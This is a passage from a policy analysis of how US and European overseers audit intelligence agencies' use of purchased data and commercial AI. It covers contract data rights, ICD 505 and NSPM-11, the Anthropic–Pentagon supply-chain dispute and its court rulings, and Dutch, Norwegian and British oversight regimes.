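One difficulty is data rights, the contract terms that determine what the government may inspect, copy or share. These rights depend partly on who paid to develop the software. If the company paid, the agency usually gets a licence to use the product, but the licence seldom covers the source code, training data or test results. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, could not share one model's damage assessments with other agencies because it had not secured the rights when it signed the contract. NGA held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff on Maven's data rights, and officials said afterwards that they still needed more training.

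Contracts can also leave an agency without a right to test. FEMA bought another AI tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Maven began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly, and NGA officials found they could not hold the vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries. An inspector general auditing Maven in its early years would have had no agreed standard to compare it with. NGA is now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts.

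Companies treat their methods as trade secrets, but an inspector general can subpoena and read them. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime, so it may never appear in the public version of an audit. The customer's secrecy can also keep details from the public. Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that its contracts, especially with customers in "secure government spaces", limit how specific it can be.

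The origin of the data is harder to establish, because the vendor itself may not fully know it. Before the Citizen Lab published its report, its director, Deibert (2026), wrote to Penlink to ask for the legal basis on which it obtained American location data and how it ensured that its suppliers followed federal law. Penlink provided some information, including an assurance that Webloc contains only locations and device identifiers, not age, gender or interests. The researchers could not verify this, and despite considerable work they could not determine where Webloc's data comes from. They think its sources have almost certainly changed since 2021, because app companies and phone makers keep cutting brokers off. An inspector general could learn more by subpoena, but might need a separate one for each company in the supply chain.

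Products can also change during a contract. One document suggests that Penlink has added locations from internet addresses to Webloc, which would make some of its locations much less precise. An agency that tested Webloc before the change would have tested a different version. A small change can also have a large effect. If an update raised the false-flag rate of the model in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the agency would get 20,000 false flags instead of 10,000, while the advertised accuracy would fall only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. GAO also warned of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time.

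Officials at all five agencies told GAO they had too few technical experts, such as data scientists, to write requirements, judge bids and check performance. Those are buyers' tasks, but inspectors general recruit from the same small pool. Agencies may also fail to record what their experts learn. FEMA staff found that a vendor's damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, and FEMA then extended the contract for a year. DHS says it has since retired the tool.

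GAO recommended that the Pentagon, DHS, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration require staff to record and share lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses. All four agreed. This should help contracting officers ask for better terms in future contracts, but it gives auditors no new right to a vendor's records under an existing one.

### The Army system that kept no log

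A dispute over an Army project shows that even the customer may see little of a vendor's system. The project, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is not an intelligence system but connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders on the battlefield. Anduril, a defence technology company, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller partners.

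In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, called the battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes him as writing, "We cannot see what users are doing." The system kept no log of what users did, and any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system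 without actual oversight".

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing security risks, and the Army said it had mitigated the problems. Officials told Axios that by August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously and reviewing every application before use (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

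These replies are plausible for a prototype that was months old. Palantir's is also compatible with the memo, because Chiulli was assessing the whole system and one secure component does not provide a log for the rest. The Army evidently kept its confidence in the companies, since DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer, still in partnership with Palantir. However, code scans do not record what users do, so the Army's public assurances about scanning do not show how complete its logs now are.

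The Army needed approval from Chiulli's office to run the system, so he could ask questions before soldiers came to depend on it, which an inspector general usually can't do. The public learned of his findings only because somebody leaked the memo. The contract form would not have helped outsiders either, because the Army used an "other transaction" agreement, which, as GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) explains, is not governed by the ordinary federal procurement rules. GAO has warned that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon also used them for its 2025 deals with four AI companies.

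### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government much harder to check. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, and in an earlier Just Security essay of the same title, she describes two layers of opacity. Classification hides national security decisions from outsiders, and the inner workings of AI systems are obscure even to the officials who use them. Overseers who get past the secrecy therefore find that those officials cannot fully explain the decision.

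*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) summarises the book's practical examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which reports to question. Deeks hopes that technology companies, among others, can act as a check on the government. Patel, who works at the Brennan Center, doubts this because the companies are pressing for more AI in national security. Deeks herself warns that vendors may misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share data and algorithms.

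Deeks is right about the outer box, and the shortage of public audits supports her view. The inner box is a less serious obstacle than the metaphor suggests. An auditor can find out that 99 flags in 100 are wrong without understanding how a model ranked the Ohio phone's owner. Error rates, versions and outcomes are ordinary records, but vendors and agencies may not keep them or may not hand them over.

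Palantir argues that a commercial platform can make oversight easier. It told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that its platforms have an "indelible audit log" that records every interaction, starting when data enters the system. Its white paper describes markings that can restrict access to a single cell of a table and stay with the data through transformations, and "checkpoints" that require users to give a reason before sensitive actions, such as exporting a file. Palantir says compliance officers and outside regulators can use the records. DHS similarly argued that FALCON's central store removes the need for multiple copies of the data and makes security and privacy controls easier to apply.

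The argument is strong when the alternative is a set of old databases whose users copy files to their own computers. A search across ten such databases leaves at best ten partial records, while a platform can keep a single record. The older systems might not show that an analyst had combined purchased location data with a tax record.

But these are a vendor's descriptions of what its software can do, and the customer decides how to set it up. An administrator chooses which actions require a reason, and whether a ticked box is enough or the user must write an explanation. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* reports that documents on FALCON obtained by campaigners raise concerns about weak account controls. If staff share accounts, as they did with DHS's phone location tools, an indelible log will record the wrong name. Penlink publishes far less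 about how Webloc processes data, so outsiders cannot make even this comparison for that product, which holds the more sensitive records.

Palantir's argument is also mostly about the people who use the platform. A good agency log would show which analyst opened the Ohio phone's record, when, and for what stated reason. It would not show how the broker got the phone's location, or how often the model that ranked the phone's owner is wrong, unless the agency had obtained that information from the companies and kept it.

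## Which rules and contract terms limit how agencies use the AI they buy?

An auditor will find error rates, model versions and outcomes on file only if someone required the agency to keep them. The intelligence community has its own rules on AI, but they rest partly on presidential memoranda, which a president can replace at any time. Companies can also write limits into their contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted a company that refused to drop two such limits, one of which concerned the surveillance of Americans.

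### The intelligence community's AI directive

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, in the last months of the Biden administration. The directive applies to AI that any of the intelligence community's 18 elements develops, buys or uses, and to AI that others use on an element's behalf. Each element must appoint a chief AI officer to oversee its AI from adoption to retirement.

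An intelligence element must approve a model it buys for the specific use, assess the model's impact, and document the model in a central registry once ODNI has designated one. The model must be auditable, and the element must audit it periodically and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance. If a contractor's AI is found to pose risks to privacy or civil liberties, ODNI must have a procedure for notifying the other elements and the Pentagon.

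If agencies followed these rules, an inspector general could review the model that ranked the owner of the Ohio phone in the shipyard search. The records would include its registry entry, its impact assessment, the decision to approve it for that kind of work, and the results of past audits. The reader of the analyst's report might also learn that AI was involved, since people who receive intelligence data should learn when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for instance through a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

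The directive covers purchased data in much less detail. An agency may train or fine-tune a model only on data that it obtained and used lawfully, and it must follow ODNI's policy on commercially available information (CAI), among other rules. But this applies only when the agency trains the model or has it trained on its behalf. So a company could train a model on bulk phone locations that no agency had approved, then sell the finished product to DIA. The directive leaves such models to later guidance from the intelligence community's chief AI officer. It also leaves the use of AI to analyse information about US persons, such as a data broker's file on Americans, to later guidance.

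The directive has three exemptions:

- Free AI that anyone can use, if the agency has not modified it, accepts the same terms as the public and obeys the law. The community's risk-management rules still apply, but the registry and audit requirements do not.
- Tests of a product that an agency is thinking of buying, if nobody uses it in operations. As under ODNI's data policy, the shipyard trial would not qualify.
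- AI that a parent department supplies to an intelligence element, if staff do not use it for intelligence purposes and it does not run on intelligence networks. A DIA employee could use the Pentagon's general chatbot to draft a leave request without triggering the directive.

Each exemption is sensible, but the first relies on staff to behave well when the agency may keep no record of what they type. GAO found face searches that had similarly gone uncounted.

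An element can also waive the minimum risk practices for itself. It must report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days, and ODNI's civil liberties officer can then see it. The directive does not require anyone to report the waiver to Congress.

### Two presidential memoranda

Directive 505 takes most of its risk rules from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, and from a framework issued with it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Agencies must now try to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers without delay.

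| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Impact assessment, realistic testing and independent evaluation for high-impact uses | Testing and evaluation of AI systems; no impact assessment in the memorandum itself |
| Privacy and civil liberties | A list of banned uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights | A ban on censorship, built-in ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
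| Accountability | Chief AI officers, inventories of high-impact uses, records of waivers | Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance at every level |

The privacy row shows the largest change. Agencies already had to refrain from unlawful surveillance, so the new ban adds little to existing law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. But the Biden rules did not deal with the central problem either, since neither president barred agencies from running a model over purchased data about Americans.

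EPIC's criticism of the text of NSPM-11 is fair, but it may prove too harsh on the system as a whole. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Where "appropriate", that policy should be consistent with the White House budget office's rules for ordinary agencies, which require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. If officials took that instruction seriously, much of what Trump rescinded could return in another form.

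The policy and a classified annex on sensitive issues were due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials issued either on time. NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy, and the public will not see the annex. Agencies could therefore be following new AI rules that outsiders cannot read, or still be waiting for them.

That uncertainty affects Directive 505. ODNI based the directive on two statutes and Executive Order 12333, so it probably remains in force without NSM-25. But agencies are supposed to carry out impact assessments "consistent with" NSM-25, and the minimum practices they may waive are those in the Biden framework. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance arrives. In the meantime, the 18 elements might give an inspector general different answers about which risk practices apply to them.

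Congress has put one part of the system into law, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. Section 6602 of the intelligence title of the annual defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, deals with the agencies' chief AI officers and with tracking the performance of the agencies' AI. Performance tracking could give an auditor outcome figures that no vendor can supply, but it does not limit the data that an agency may feed to the model.

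NSPM-11 places more requirements on suppliers than on agencies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. These provisions came amid the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which was then three months old and before two courts.

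### The terms Anthropic would not drop

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

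Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that attack without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

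Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon two reasons for the surveillance ban. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A supplier has no special authority on the first point, although it may be right, but it is well placed to make the second because it knows its product's faults better than the customer does.

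On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the undisputed account, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

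Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, then told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.

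### Two laws, two courts

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on restrictions and its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and claimed it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this claim referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

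The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before use, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to press reports, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model Mythos in April.

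Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the first of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She did not hold that the Pentagon must accept Anthropic's terms, and the government remains free to choose another supplier.

Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a challenge to the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic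 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length.

Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

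Judge Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words such as "sabotage", involves deception, and that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, which is narrower. The two courts are much harder to reconcile on speech, since they reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted after looking at the same weeks of events. Michael's memo is strong evidence for Lin's conclusion because it lists Anthropic's hostility in the press as something that made the risk worse. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, which supports the majority's account.

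On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The court did not appear to have answered by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

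### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes. In early March, after public criticism, it published an additional clause that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The Pentagon understands the clause to rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

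OpenAI's clause therefore explicitly covers purchased data, while the ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" does not. The two bans also have different triggers, and each would cover something the other would not.

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a month of location data for every phone near an army base in Texas and uses a model to pick out people who behave like foreign spies. Most of the phones belong to Americans. Under Anthropic's terms, the agency would have to argue that scanning thousands of Americans is not mass surveillance. Under OpenAI's clause, it could say it was looking for foreigners and was not deliberately tracking any American. Under an "any lawful use" term, it would need only the approvals its own rules require.

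OpenAI's clause appears to forbid the agency from using purchased data to follow one American, such as the owner of the Ohio phone. Anthropic's terms do not forbid this, because watching one person is not mass surveillance.

OpenAI's clause is also ambiguous because its restriction applies "consistent with applicable laws". An agency's lawyer could argue that it therefore forbids only what the law already forbids, and that buying the data is legal. The better reading is that the clause forbids more than the law does, because otherwise its sentence on commercially acquired data would be pointless, and lawyers usually try to give every sentence in a contract some effect. But a court is unlikely to settle this, since neither side has much reason to sue.

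OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under the deal unless the contract changed. So the clause, when published, did not apply to the Pentagon agencies whose data purchases are best known.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, to run their AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. The full contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether all eight have protections on purchased data, or how those compare with OpenAI's. The agreements show that Hegseth was right in February that the Pentagon had other vendors, so a company that holds out for a restriction can lose the business without changing what the Pentagon can do.

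### Who should decide what is lawful

The administration holds that elected officials and their appointees must decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

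There is a serious argument against letting suppliers set their own limits on how agencies use AI. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company can change its usage policy whenever its owners or commercial interests change. If every supplier wrote its own limits, an analyst might be allowed to do a task with one model but not with another. Agencies and suppliers would also dispute the meaning of phrases like "mass surveillance", possibly during an operation.

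The radio station WFMD reported that in February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. If so, the ban would have restricted the Pentagon little, although it could reasonably object to letting a supplier judge whether it had complied.

Critics answer that Parnell's assurance depends on what counts as surveillance. Much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance may be legal if the agencies are right that buying the data needs no warrant. With approval only from its own officials, an agency could buy a year of phone locations for a whole city, have a model write a paragraph on each person's home, job, church and doctor, and call every step lawful.

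Amodei made a related point when he argued to the Pentagon that the law predates the technology. Before language models, an agency with a hundred million location records needed analysts to make sense of them, so the size of its staff limited how many Americans it could study. A contract that allows all lawful uses removes that practical limit without adding a legal one.

The government has the stronger case on who should decide how agencies use AI, which is that elected officials should. But Congress has never voted to let intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk. The agencies inferred that power from gaps in older laws. Anthropic was not overruling Congress by refusing to help, and the Pentagon could and did buy another product. The blacklisting of Anthropic, which went beyond ending a contract, is much harder to defend. A contract is still a poor way to settle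 the matter, because its limits bind only one customer and one supplier and end with the contract. Congress could settle it for every supplier at once, and several pending bills would restrict agencies' purchases of data.

Deeks hoped that technology companies would act as a check on secret uses of AI. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that tries to do so risks a formal finding that it endangers national security. Large companies with many other customers might accept that risk, but a small firm that sells mainly to the Pentagon probably would not.

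### Who would notice a breach

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's ban, the company would have had trouble finding out whether anyone broke it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its policy. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring cannot block a request.

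An inspector general could use those scores to decide which sessions to examine first. But the court's order does not explain what makes a prompt risky, and a breach might look harmless from the prompt alone. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise a 5,000-row spreadsheet in which each row describes a week of an American's life. The inspector general would need to see the spreadsheet as well as the prompt to spot a breach.

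OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. If that works as described, OpenAI could notice a breach that Anthropic could not. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, but he runs a competitor and wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. Secrecy is the more practical limit, because an OpenAI engineer who saw an analyst tracking Americans on a classified network could not tell the press or, in most cases, colleagues without clearance. The engineer could report it to an inspector general, though, since the procedure for urgent concerns covers contractors.

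NSPM-11 may restrict what OpenAI's software can do about a breach. Under it, agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" a system that personnel depend on. If the approval condition applies to all four actions, a filter that refuses certain requests is acceptable as long as the government agreed to it. If it applies only to modifying a system, any filter that a supplier controls could break the rule.

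The Pentagon can also hold a supplier's questions against it. One of the reasons Michael gave for distrusting Anthropic was that an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic put before the D.C. Circuit, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Other suppliers now know that the Pentagon may treat such a question as evidence of a security risk, whatever its intent. Yet for a supplier that cannot see prompts, asking a partner is one of the few ways it could learn of a breach of its terms.

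The people whose data the agency analysed are in the weakest position. They are not parties to the contract, so they generally could not enforce it, and they would probably never learn that a model had profiled them. NSPM-11 expressly gives no one a right to sue under it.

Within the government, an inspector general can read both the contract and the agency's logs, but can check whether staff obeyed a restriction only if they know it exists. Directive 505 would help if its registry recorded each model's contractual limits, which the directive neither requires nor rules out. A supplier could help more by negotiating terms that require the agency to keep the prompts, data and outputs for a fixed period, and that give the inspector general a copy of the restrictions on the day the contract begins. Neither term would give the company a veto over operations, so the Pentagon's main objection to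 Anthropic's terms would not apply.

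## How do other democracies oversee these purchases?

In the United States, most limits on bought data come from executive policy and contracts, and the legal argument is mainly about whether a purchase counts as a search. European lawyers usually ask first whether a law permits the purchase. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state needs a legal basis to interfere with private life, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. A Norwegian or Dutch intelligence service that buys phone location data therefore has to point to a statute, and a watchdog can object that no statute fits.

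### What overseers told Interface

The think tank Interface sent a 39-question form to staff of intelligence oversight bodies in Europe and North America, and ten delegations answered in writing. Staff from 12 bodies in 11 countries then discussed the answers at a workshop at the Council of Europe in May 2025. Interface published its study on 16 June 2026.

All but one delegation said that nobody has to tell them when an agency is about to sign a contract for commercial data. According to the study's summary, none has binding power to delay or stop a contract, although one passage in the main text says only that "almost all" lack it. One oversight body can review existing contracts and recommend that an agency change or end them, but Interface could not find out whether that body had ever done so.

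Seven delegations said their remit covers the sharing of bought data with other agencies and foreign services, but none reported auditing it. Five said they had not, and the others gave no answer or had audited other kinds of sharing.

Nine of the ten delegations at the workshop can read the agencies' records of how staff used bought data, and the tenth can ask for copies. Only one participant answered a question about logs on a company's servers, and said that the agencies in that country would not grant access to them. One body can compel companies to help with its inquiries, which surprised most of the others.

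Ten delegations are too few for percentages to mean much. People answered anonymously and as individuals, so outsiders cannot match an answer to a country and check it against that country's law. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. On the form, half of the countries said that at least some purchases need advance approval, but when Interface asked for a show of hands at the workshop on whether anybody outside the executive had to approve, only two countries said yes.

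Oversight bodies' unflattering answers are probably the most reliable, since a body has little reason to claim falsely that it neglected part of its remit. It has more reason to overstate its access to logs, and one delegation admitted that it lacks the software to interpret them. Even so, "none has audited this" may slightly overstate the neglect. Commercial data is not a legal category in most of these countries, so an audit of bulk data could include purchased files without labelling them as such.

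### The Netherlands

The Dutch case illustrates the labelling problem. The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. An independent committee, the CTIVD, checks whether they obey the law.

The CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight committee, reported in 2018 on bulk datasets that third parties offered online, and summarised that work in its 2024 report on agents who operate on the internet, *Toezichtrapport over de inzet van virtuele agenten*. In one of the earlier cases, an employee had opened an account under an assumed identity to buy a dataset. The committee asked the services to set clear internal rules on which legal power covers which kind of acquisition, to justify each acquisition in writing, and to check straight afterwards whether they needed all the data.

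The 2024 report covers January 2020 to June 2023, when online agents obtained dozens of bulk datasets, some with tens of millions of records. The committee sampled five agents and found the services' conduct generally lawful, but identified three unlawful acts. The AIVD could not produce the original permission for one agent. An MIVD agent had broken into a computer after his permission to commit offences lapsed. The MIVD had also filed some datasets under the wrong power, as if volunteers had supplied them, which would have let it keep the data longer. It has since destroyed those datasets.

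Six years after the 2018 advice, the services had still not fully followed it, because they did not properly record whether they had checked which data they needed. The committee also warned that publicly available data can still be seriously intrusive.

Interface reads the 2018 and 2024 reports as evidence of a marked rise in purchases. The 2024 report does not quite support that, because it gives no count of purchases. Many of the datasets had been freely accessible online, and most of those came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. They were mostly about people in countries the services were investigating. The report is good evidence of how the services handle bulk data from outsiders, but much weaker evidence about brokers.

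The Dutch interior and defence ministers (2024) accepted two of the committee's three recommendations in full and the third in part. According to Interface, the government announced improvements in March 2025 to how the services choose the legal basis and process the data. It did not create a specific legal basis for buying data, and Interface says Dutch law still lacks one.

Dutch rules are stricter about how a service handles data it already has. Since 2020, a temporary regulation has required the services to assess every bulk dataset, however they obtained it, for what it reveals about identity, location, contacts and private life. The responsible minister then assigns one of three levels of access before anyone may use it, and the CTIVD receives notice each time. At the strictest level, only designated specialists and approved investigation teams may use the data, each permission lasts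 a year, and the service must reconsider every year whether to delete the dataset.

The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined whether the services follow these rules. The committee considered the rules adequate but found that the services did not always follow them. Data was scattered across systems without central control, some datasets had never been recognised as bulk data, and in several cases employees could open restricted datasets without authorisation. The committee searched the services' own systems and published everything unlawful that it found, with no separate secret version of the report.

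The regulation counts a dataset as less intrusive if it is public, meaning that everyone can get it. The CTIVD objected that the services sometimes labelled leaked data public, as well as data that companies sell, whatever the price. In their reply of 1 July, the interior and defence ministers (2026) agreed that a high price can now be a reason to drop the label, and that doubtful cases will count as not public. But they denied that their reading was questionable, citing the notes to a new criminal procedure code, which treat data on the open market as public even if not everyone could afford it. That is close to the American definition of publicly available information. The ministers added that in practice a dataset's content, not its label, decides its access level.

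The ministers entirely rejected the committee's recommendation for a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together. The committee wanted one because analysts can combine what they find in each dataset. A file of unnamed phones, for example, reveals far more when combined with a property register. The ministers answered that the framework could place heavy restrictions on almost harmless datasets. They are right that nobody could weigh every dataset against every other, but the committee had asked only for a way to decide when to assess datasets together. Datasets that analysts can search together in one tool would be the obvious place to start.

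The source of the data still affects how long a service may keep it. The services may keep a hacked dataset for 18 months and then need a minister's permission each year to keep it longer, which the CTIVD can overrule. The committee lists purchases from companies under the general power to use open sources, and the service itself only has to review data obtained that way periodically. The CTIVD has advised basing these rules on how intrusive the data is. The ministers say they will consider that when revising the intelligence law.

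### Norway

Norway's EOS Committee, which parliament appoints, has reported more than once that the Norwegian Intelligence Service buys metadata from companies. Metadata is information about communications, such as who contacted whom, rather than their content. The committee did not name the companies or describe the datasets. According to Interface, it concluded that the practice lacked a clear legal basis and was unlawful under the current rules.

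Norway's Ministry of Defence answered that it now generally treats such purchases as the collection of openly available information and applies the same procedures. This helps people in Norway because the law's general ban on collecting information about people inside the country then also applies to bought data. The answer is less convincing as a reply to the committee, which has publicly disputed whether the rules on public information can cover these purchases.

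### The United Kingdom

Britain has gone further than the other countries here in regulating data that stays with a vendor. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a warrant before an intelligence agency could keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", meaning a large set of personal data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. In its annual report for 2019, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supervises the agencies' use of these powers, pointed out a way around the Act. An agency could search a dataset on somebody else's computers and never need the warrant. Parliament closed much of that gap in 2024, and Interface describes the resulting three regimes:

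- Part 7 covers sensitive datasets that an agency holds. A minister issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it.
- Part 7A covers datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency's head authorises their use, again with a Judicial Commissioner's approval unless an approved category already covers them.
- Part 7B covers datasets that stay with a third party and are not generally available. It requires a minister's warrant and a Judicial Commissioner's approval, as Part 7 does.

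If the judge refuses a Part 7B warrant, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider, and the Commissioner's refusal is final.

Under these rules, a dataset does not qualify for the lighter regime just because it is for sale. The agency must consider factors such as whether the data is sensitive, whether people made it public themselves or consented, and whether the publisher released it responsibly. IPCO has applied similar reasoning to AI. It accepts that the purpose matters when an agency wants data to train a model, but says that training does not necessarily lower people's expectation of privacy and may raise it. US policy, by contrast, exempts research data from the approval process for sensitive purchases if the agency meets certain conditions.

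Suppose a British agency licensed the platform from the shipyard example, with the phone locations still on the vendor's servers. It would probably need a Part 7B warrant before an analyst drew a box on the map, whereas an American agency needs no outside approval. The judge would approve access to a dataset, not the search for a particular phone. One warrant lasts 12 months and can cover several datasets, including some that do not exist yet. The regime does not apply if a vendor employee examines the data and reports back, so the agency could get its list of visitors without that warrant. The Act also does not regulate the purchase itself.

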